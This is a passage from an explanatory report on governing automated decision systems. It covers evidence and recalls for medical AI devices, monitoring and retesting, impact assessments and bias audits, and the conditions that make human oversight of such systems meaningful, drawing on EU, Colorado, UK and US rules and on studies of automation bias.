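| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of its cases. The result also depends on what researchers count. Emory's AUC was 0.90 per hospital encounter but 0.76 when they counted every prediction over the hospital stay.

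The study left out up to 30 percent of sepsis cases at one site because the new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers also measured accuracy after launch, when an alert might have prompted the tests and antibiotics they used to define a case. Sepsis rates stayed about the same, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

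A product can stay in use despite clear evidence of a problem. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Evidence and recalls for medical AI

Medical devices need authorisation before sale, so their evidence should be better than most. Windecker and colleagues checked the public FDA records of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 56 percent of them. Another 24 percent were recorded as having no such study, and there was no information either way for the rest. Of the 505 reported studies, only 12 were identifiably randomised, and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

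Very few studies measured whether patients did better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials, of which three had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true number is probably higher because the search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, but a hospital choosing a device would also have trouble finding the missing trials.

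Weak evidence may lead to recalls, but this is less certain. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. About 43 percent of those events came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as company type and medical specialty.

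*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the raw figures, with companies recalling 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment. A typical device with no reported safety problems had an estimated 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Where the records didn't say whether there was a study, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

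Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that monitors its product carefully may recall it more often than one that doesn't, and a device that nobody uses is unlikely to be recalled. Products that combine software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 recalled devices in the 2026 study, and some of their faults may have had nothing to do with AI. Together, the two studies moderately support requiring clinical evidence, but they don't show how many recalls such a rule would prevent.

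### Staged release, monitoring and retesting

If no test before launch can settle the matter, an agency can launch gradually and keep checking. It might start with 500 applications and double-check every refusal. At the error rates from the earlier test, about 375 of the 500 applicants would be eligible, and the software would wrongly refuse about 15 of them, half of whom would be irregular earners. The agency would probably notice that pattern. But a failure that affects one application in 1,000 has only a 39 percent chance of appearing among 500, so a gradual launch is much better at finding common errors than rare ones.

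Regulators could also grant approval in stages. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances for medical devices, which would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data. This would give companies a reason to finish their studies, though a regulator may find it hard to withdraw a product that hospitals depend on.

Monitoring after launch needs a baseline that measures the same thing as the threshold for suspending the system. The agency's earlier stop rule was to suspend the system if more than 3 percent of refusals were wrong. The test's 4 percent figure can't be compared with that limit because it is a share of eligible applicants, not of refusals. If the software also correctly refused all 500 ineligible applicants in the test, it made 560 refusals, of which 60, or nearly 11 percent, were wrong. At that rate, the rule would have required the agency to suspend the system on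 the first day.

Appeals may be few, so the agency should also pick refusals at random and have someone who can't see the score decide those cases again. With 100 such checks a month, a jump from 11 to 21 percent would probably show up within a month or two. A rise from 11 to 14 percent could take about seven months to distinguish from chance, and during that time the agency would send out many wrongful refusals.

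Tests of the software alone will miss problems that come from how people use a product. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. That is a reason to monitor the caseworkers' decisions as well as the scores.

A system needs a new test after a significant modification. Levy and Perl would require recertification whenever a developer materially updates a system or its field of use changes. If the housing company updated its software every month, testing each update on 3,000 new cases would require 36,000 cases a year. The agency could save effort by running the old and new versions on the same files and examining only the applications where the recommendation changed. That would reveal new errors, but not errors both versions share.

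Retesting only after a software change would miss the payroll switch or the factory closure, since neither alters the software. A sensible schedule would also require retesting at a fixed interval, such as once a year, and when the applicants or their data change.

### What an impact assessment adds

A benchmark can show that the software wrongly refuses 4 percent of eligible applicants. It can't show that an eviction takes eight weeks while an appeal takes twelve, or that some applicants can't use the online appeal form. An impact assessment can reveal these problems if the assessors look for them. They can also compare the software with alternatives, such as hiring more caseworkers or simplifying the income rule, and conclude that the agency shouldn't buy it.

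How much the evidence can prove depends on the quality of the assessment, and there is little research on whether assessments predict or prevent harm. Irigoyen and colleagues found that methods for assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or specific to one field, without thorough testing in real organisations. In the US, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) matched 1,332 federal uses of AI across the government's annual inventories. Agencies had to report on impact assessment in both years for only 26 of them, too few to show much about progress. The inventories recorded whether a use had an impact assessment, which is a poor guide to the assessment's quality.

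Developers' own reports also have large gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) checked whether 186 of these reports covered seven kinds of social impact. Half omitted even the best-covered kind, and 92 percent omitted the least-covered.

New York City offers the best-documented test of mandatory bias audits. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires. Employers that don't use such tools have nothing to publish, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

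Official checks were not much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

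Public agencies' checks on their own systems were weak too. Government Technology reported that an earlier audit by the Comptroller covered four state agencies, including the prison and motor vehicle departments. None had regularly audited its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. New York City has since started a risk-assessment process for its own tools, but City & State (2026) reports that some of those assessments are voluntary and that city agencies report their own AI use.

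An honest audit can also be too narrow. *Applied and Filtered* examined only bias and fairness because of its funding conditions, so it did not cover privacy or people's means of redress. The audit discloses this limit, which at least lets readers know what it left out.

Reporting could be improved with little effort. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items for every audit to disclose, none of which requires an institution to collect new demographic data. The housing agency could similarly print the error rate for irregular earners directly below the average.

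## What makes human oversight meaningful

Tests and audits will miss some errors, so frameworks also rely on people to catch them once a system is running. "Human oversight" can mean any of four arrangements, and an agency may have one without the others.

Approval means a person decides each case before the decision takes effect, as the housing caseworker does. Supervision means someone watches the system as a whole and steps in when it behaves oddly. If the software issued decisions on its own, a supervisor might check a daily chart of refusals by district. She would never open most files, but she could notice that refusals had doubled since a change in the payroll data.

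Human review on request happens after the decision and covers only the people who ask for it. Institutional control is the agency's power to decide whether to use the system, for which applicants, and with what cut-off score. That power belongs to people such as the programme head, not to the caseworker.

Suppose the software would wrongly refuse 300 eligible applicants a year, or 4 percent of 7,500. If caseworkers check every recommended refusal and catch half of the mistakes, 150 wrongful refusals remain. If nobody checks the refusals and only a fifth of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, even a reviewer who corrects 90 percent of those cases leaves 246 wrongful refusals, because most of the mistakes never reach him. If the agency makes the company fix the income projection so that irregular earners face the same error rate as everyone else, about 173 remain even without any checks.

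### Where the word "meaningful" comes from

Lawyers were debating human control of autonomous weapons well before the EU wrote oversight into its AI law, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi note in *Better together?* (2025). Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained in a 2016 briefing paper for the group that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, has no real control. A caseworker who clicks "refuse" whenever the software recommends refusal is in much the same position, though less is at stake.

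The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, instead requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser requirement than control. A commander can exercise it when deciding where and when to launch a weapon, even if nobody approves each target. If these standards applied to housing benefit, a programme head might meet the American one by carefully deciding to adopt the software, while Article 36's would probably require someone to consider each refusal.

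Data protection law separately developed a requirement that human oversight be "meaningful". France restricted decisions based solely on automated profiles in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, which later became Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation can easily evade a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who only clicks a button. The EU's data protection authorities therefore specified, in guidelines revised in 2018, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

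### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by proposing two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose legislators want to help people whose yearly income is low. Two applicants have the same yearly income, but one earned it evenly and the other earned an unusual amount last month. The legislators have equal reason to help both, so a system that tracked that reason would treat them alike. The housing software refuses the second applicant because of when she was paid, which the legislators did not care about.

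Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the housing case, the company's engineer knows how the projection works but has perhaps never thought about evictions. The programme head knows that she answers for the scheme but doesn't know about the projection. The caseworker's name is on the refusal, and he knows little about either. If nobody has both kinds of understanding, the system fails the tracing condition.

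On this account, involving a person in each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The present software meets neither condition, even though a caseworker is involved. Software that averaged twelve payslips and issued decisions automatically could meet both, provided a well-informed programme head took responsibility for it.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track. A finance ministry might accept software that refuses too many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be morally relevant, which rules out the crudest cases, but officials can still disagree in good faith about how to balance wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

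Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons for human oversight: correcting bias and error, having somebody to hold accountable, and bringing empathy to decisions. Tracking helps with error and tracing helps with accountability, but empathy is harder to build in beforehand. Suppose the applicant's high month included money that colleagues had collected for her mother's funeral. A person could see why that shouldn't count as earnings, but the designers may never have thought of it. This seems a good reason to give applicants access to a person even when the software is accurate on average.

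### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats oversight mainly as a question of design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
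- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

All five abilities concern the system rather than the applicant. The housing company could provide clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance, an explanation of the score and an override button, leave the applicant's payslips off the screen, and still argue that it had complied. The counterargument is that nobody can sensibly override an income projection without seeing the income, but this has to be inferred from Article 14.

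Article 14 also covers what overseers are able to do. Article 26 separately requires the agency, as deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Corrêa and colleagues criticise this division of duties between provider and deployer. They also find that the Act lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last. They add that explanations of a system's output can encourage over-reliance.

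The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm 10 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they would both confirm only 1 percent of them. The real figure is probably higher because a blurry photograph can mislead both of them. If the second person knows that the first has agreed, it could be close to 10 percent.

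EU or national law can waive the EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a match, where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A police force may therefore need fewer people to confirm a match than a stadium operator, though a mistake by the police could lead to a wrongful arrest. The Act never requires a second person to check housing benefit decisions.

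### Colorado's reviewer

Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology defines the "meaningful human review" that a person can request after an adverse decision the technology materially influenced. According to Holland & Knight's (2026) summary of the signed law, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider primary evidence, be trained for the review, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. Legislators amended the bill several times in the two weeks between its introduction and the governor's signature, but the conditions for reviewers remained (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

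Assuming the law covers the agency, "primary evidence" is the most useful of these conditions for the housing applicant. It means her payslips rather than a score derived from them. Her separate right to correct personal data probably wouldn't help, because the payroll records are accurate and only the projection is wrong. As Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026), a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, Colorado's right of correction doesn't extend to predictions or scores.

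The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The first full draft was the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August. It would add a good deal to the statute:

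- Whenever feasible, the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate.
- Upper management must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect him from retaliation.
- Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.
- The deployer must finish the review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime.
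- The reply must give reasons specific to the person's evidence, not a description of the system's general logic.

The statute's ban on automated help does not cover tools that only organise or summarise information, so a reviewer could probably still use software to find and sort the payslips.

The August draft would also have the reviewer choose a type of review that could change the outcome. In one example, a property manager's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of rental violations, but the data omit that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the software would not help, so the reviewer has to consider the new evidence. In another example, the tenant has a spotless record and the data are correct, so the reviewer audits the software. If the company can't fix the software, the reviewer decides the case afresh.

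In a third example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the review ends once the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. This could cause trouble if a housing reviewer copied the approach and stopped after confirming that the software had multiplied last month's pay by twelve as designed. The draft calls for a review of further evidence where the software considered the wrong factors or the circumstances were atypical, but the applicant gets that review only if the reviewer first recognises that her case qualifies.

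### How much review is "commercially reasonable"

Colorado requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed seven factors for judging what is reasonable, none of them decisive by itself: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the harm is reversible, the value of looking at primary evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable.

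The draft presumes that review is reasonable for a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". If an applicant who was refused housing benefit has already lost her home, the agency's ability to pay the arrears later is a weak argument that the refusal is reversible. The draft also applies the presumption to a refused lease renewal, and does not make this depend on whether the tenant could find another flat.

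A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The last ground is often circular, because the agency usually can't know a review would make no difference until somebody has looked at the evidence, and by then most of the review is done. The exception would be safer if it covered only cases where the outcome is legally certain, such as when an applicant lives outside the area the scheme serves.

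The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, so some of these details may have changed. In the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the section on human review is still too prescriptive. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This reading omits the statutory duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output, which are harder to meet than the duty to train someone.

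Consumer groups have the opposite worry. EPIC, a privacy group that commented jointly with two other organisations, considers the draft a positive step but argues that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Reading "commercially reasonable" broadly would be one obvious way to do so, though the groups may not have had that phrase in mind.

Enforcement is also weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to review, and until 2030 he must first give the deployer 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks a correction is possible. An applicant cannot sue under this law for a better review, even if the reviewer only glanced at the score and agreed with it.

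### The other tests

California's test of human involvement has three parts, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently based on that analysis. A business that fails the test must generally offer people either a way to opt out of the technology or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

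Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions under a contract or with consent, but people then have the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a national law, which must include its own safeguards.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so "meaningful", a word regulators had used in guidance, is now in the statute. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, but the statute doesn't list what a reviewer must do. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful with safeguards, including human intervention on request,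 although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The US federal memorandum M-25-21 is looser than Colorado's rules. Its minimum practices include training that enables operators to interpret and act on the output, but it doesn't define what an adequate reviewer knows or does. An agency could adopt Colorado's conditions or decide that much less is suitable.

| Test | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Independence from the output |
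|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and how to read its output | Competence and training | At most implied by "necessary support" | Override or halt | Awareness of automation bias |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Primary evidence; the system's inputs, limits and main factors | Training | Not mentioned | Approve, modify or override | Must not default to the output |
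| California's rules | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not mentioned | Make or change the decision | Must analyse the information |
| GDPR guidelines | All relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Not mentioned | Change the decision | More than a token gesture |
| UK law since 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Must consider the role of profiling |
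| M-25-21 | Not specified | Training to interpret and act on the output | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Whether the five conditions are necessary

The tests suggest that meaningful oversight requires information, competence, authority and independence from the output. It also requires time, because the other four are of little use without it.

A reviewer clearly needs information about the case, but needs information about the software only if they rely on it. Someone who works out an applicant's eligibility from twelve payslips and never opens the score doesn't need to know how the software calculated it. Most caseworkers will see the score, though, so Colorado is probably right to require both kinds of information.

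To be competent, a caseworker has to know the benefit rules as well as the software. He may understand that the score comes from a projection, but he will miss the error if he doesn't know that the legal limit applies to income over the whole year.

The time a reviewer needs varies by case. At twelve minutes a file, enough to check every payslip, reviewing 10,000 applications a year would take 2,000 hours. Suppose the agency has budgeted 1,000 hours. It can't fully check every file, but the software recommended refusal in 28 percent of cases in the earlier test. At that rate, spending twelve minutes on each recommended refusal and two minutes on each recommended approval would take 800 hours. Some wrongful approvals would get through, which is reasonable if wrongful refusals do more damage.

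Overseers need authority over decisions to approve them or review them on request, but they can do other useful work without it. A supervisor who can't change any decision may notice a pattern and report it to the programme head. Her oversight depends on whether the programme head listens, so somebody in the chain needs the authority to act.

A reviewer can be independent of the system's output, of the original decision-maker, or of both. He is independent of the output if he reaches a view for his own reasons, even if he looks at the score. He is independent of the original decision-maker if he is a different person, which Colorado's August draft would require where feasible. A colleague who reads only the score may be independent of the first caseworker but still rely entirely on the software.

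### Whether they are sufficient

A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still not use them. Colorado and California partly address this by requiring reviewers to consider or analyse the evidence, while Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to intervene.

Reviewers also can't detect some mistakes from the file alone. If the agency matched the applicant to another person's payroll record, and the reviewer has only that record, even a careful reviewer will confirm the wrong result. Letting the applicant comment would help more here than giving the reviewer more training.

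Other problems lie in the policy itself. If the law really did base yearly income on a single month, the reviewer would have to apply it, however unfair the result. Only institutional control or the legislature could correct that.

A person's involvement should count as oversight only if the person meets all five conditions. Meeting them doesn't guarantee good decisions, and how often people who meet them catch errors is an empirical question.

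### Four housing-benefit reviewers

The first reviewer is well trained, can see every document and is free to override the software, but he has only 20 seconds per case. At that speed he would finish a year's 10,000 applications in about 56 hours. He could perhaps confirm an obvious approval, but he couldn't read twelve payslips. He also couldn't consider the primary evidence, as Colorado requires, or analyse the other relevant information, as California requires. Under the EU AI Act, the company's design might be adequate, and the fault would lie with the agency for not supporting its overseer.

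A regulator could fairly easily detect a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a case if deployers had to keep timestamps of each review, as Colorado's August draft would require. A minimum time per case would be a cruder remedy, since a reviewer could leave the file open while doing something else.

The reviewer who sees only the score has plenty of time and full authority, but he can only guess which refusals to override. In the earlier test, the software made 560 refusals, of which 60 were wrong. If he overrode refusals at random, he would approve about eight ineligible applicants for every eligible one. His review fails Colorado's test and the GDPR guidelines, and almost certainly California's test. Whether it satisfies Article 14 is less clear, because the five abilities don't expressly include seeing the applicant's documents.

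A reviewer can have the documents and the time he needs and still lack real authority if his manager marks him down each time he overrides the system. An inspector who read only his job description might conclude that he has enough authority. Colorado's August draft addresses this problem most clearly because it protects reviewers from steering and retaliation.

Extra paperwork can also penalize overrides, though less openly. If accepting a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a two-page form, a busy reviewer will tend to accept. The August draft would avoid this by requiring a written justification whether the reviewer approves, modifies or overrides the output. The agency can still check overrides, since caseworkers have biases too, but it should check approvals just as carefully.

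The last reviewer reads the payslips, reaches his own view, and agrees with the software in the 99 percent of cases where it is right. He catches the mistakes in the rest. He meets all five conditions, and it would make no sense to require him to disagree more often. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in comments to Colorado that oversight should be judged by whether a person has the practical ability and authority to override an output, not by how often he does so. The Chamber is right about frequency, but ability and authority are not enough, because a reviewer can have both and still approve outputs without opening the files.

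The October draft would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would apply even when a reviewer reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. That objection would be fair if the presumption could not be rebutted, but the draft lets a deployer rebut it, for instance by showing independent review of substantial information. Only the agency can keep records of how its reviewers work, so it seems reasonable to require the agency to produce them.

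The August draft treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal would be poor evidence on its own, because a reviewer who decided at random would reverse many decisions. A careful reviewer would also have no reversal to point to in the many cases where the software was right.

Two simple checks would distinguish an official who assesses each application himself from a colleague who accepts every AI recommendation. The agency could plant 50 invented applications with wrong recommendations among the real ones. If the official catches 45 and his colleague catches none, the agency can tell them apart without sending any real applicant a wrong letter. It could also ask both to record their decisions on a random sample of real files before seeing the AI's score, which would provide evidence, recorded at the time, that they made their own judgements.

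## Whether human oversight catches errors

Planted applications would tell one agency whether its own reviewers catch mistakes. Lawmakers who require oversight everywhere rely on a more general argument, which has three premises:

- Overseers can recognise a system's errors.
- They act on the errors they recognise.
- Their overrides, taken together, improve outcomes.

If all three hold, the argument goes, oversight makes an otherwise risky system acceptable.

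Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies require of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). That paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that people and machines work better together.

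### The arithmetic of overrides

If a system errs at rate e, and overseers correct a share d of its errors but wrongly overturn a share f of its correct outputs, the final error rate is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. The first term is the rate of errors overseers miss, and the second is the rate of errors they introduce.

If a system errs in 8 percent of cases (e), and overseers correct 40 percent of its errors (d) but wrongly overturn 3 percent of its correct outputs (f), then in 1,000 cases the system makes 80 errors. Overseers correct 32 of them but also overturn about 28 of the 920 correct outputs, so about 76 errors remain. Roughly 60 overrides have reduced the number of errors by only about four.

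Oversight breaks even when overseers correct as many errors as they introduce. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and overseers correct a fraction d of its errors but wrongly change a fraction f of its correct outputs. They break even when ed = (1 − e)f, or d = f(1 − e)/e. If e is 8 percent and f is 3 percent, the break-even detection rate is 0.03 × 0.92 / 0.08, or 34.5 percent.

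| System's error rate | Break-even detection rate if f = 3% | Break-even detection rate if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 100%, so impossible | 49% |
| 4% | 72% | 24% |
| 8% | 34.5% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 17% | 6% |

On accuracy alone, human oversight is hardest to justify for the most accurate systems. If a system errs in 2 percent of cases, overseers who wrongly overturn 3 percent of its correct outputs increase the total number of errors, even if they catch every error the system makes.

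The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in housing benefit some are worse than others. In the agency's test, the software refused 560 applicants, 60 of them wrongly. Suppose caseworkers review only the refusals, reverse 24 of the wrong ones, and also approve 40 of the 500 ineligible applicants. Total errors rise from 60 to 76, but 24 more eligible people get their benefit. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful approval, which is probably the case.

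### Recognising errors

Much of the evidence on whether people notice errors comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this evidence, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

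When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the experts followed bad advice too often.

Those figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the readings, and real products err far less often. But the experiment may not exaggerate the problem, since radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have more reason to be suspicious than those who see one a month.

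A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If the result generalises, a caseworker whose software highlights suspicious payslips may look less carefully at the others.

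Wrong advice can also mislead reviewers when it comes from a person. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell about equally in both cases. A second caseworker who knows what the first one decided faces the same risk.

Some errors cannot be detected from a single case. Sánchez points out that clinicians who used the original Epic sepsis model saw one alert at a time and could not have judged from those alerts how the model performed across a hospital. Similarly, in the housing agency, only a supervisor with figures for all refusals would be likely to notice a pattern.

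Overseers may also lose the skills they need to recognise errors. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

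The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Because this was a before-and-after comparison over a short period, a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of it. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, using the same kind of tool raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A hospital might sensibly accept some loss of unaided skill for this gain, as long as nobody relies on the endoscopists to work just as well when the AI fails.

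Some evidence from outside medicine is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff wrong risk scores for some children. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with information from the call and the family's records. A housing caseworker would need similar information, such as payslips, to check a score this way.

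### Acting on what they see

The largest experiment on oversight and discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The inputs to a "generic" model included gender and nationality, which a "fair" model left out.

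Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model, and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the two models about equally. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

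Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the machine, and they found no automation bias. Both models still shifted the professionals' choices on average, which can happen without anyone deferring to the AI every time.

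The generic model was about 91 percent accurate in the researchers' checks, against 85 percent for the other model, so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Some may have recognised the discrimination and accepted it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. If the same happens at work, teaching overseers to spot discrimination won't be enough, since their employer also has to want them to stop it.

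In an American experiment described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences. The participants' choices came to mirror those preferences, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Employers can also discourage overrides more directly. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

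Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, is even closer to the housing example. It compared tax records with the income people had reported, and often assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year, roughly the reverse of the housing software's mistake. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.

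### When overrides improve outcomes

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide the broadest evidence on the third premise, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

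The first comparison is somewhat encouraging for an agency that now relies on caseworkers alone. The second is the relevant one for a law that requires a person to check the software, and in that comparison the combination usually does worse. Neither figure predicts the result in a particular office, because the experiments varied greatly. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

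*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of mostly older AI, found much the same pattern in 106 experiments. It also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

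| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

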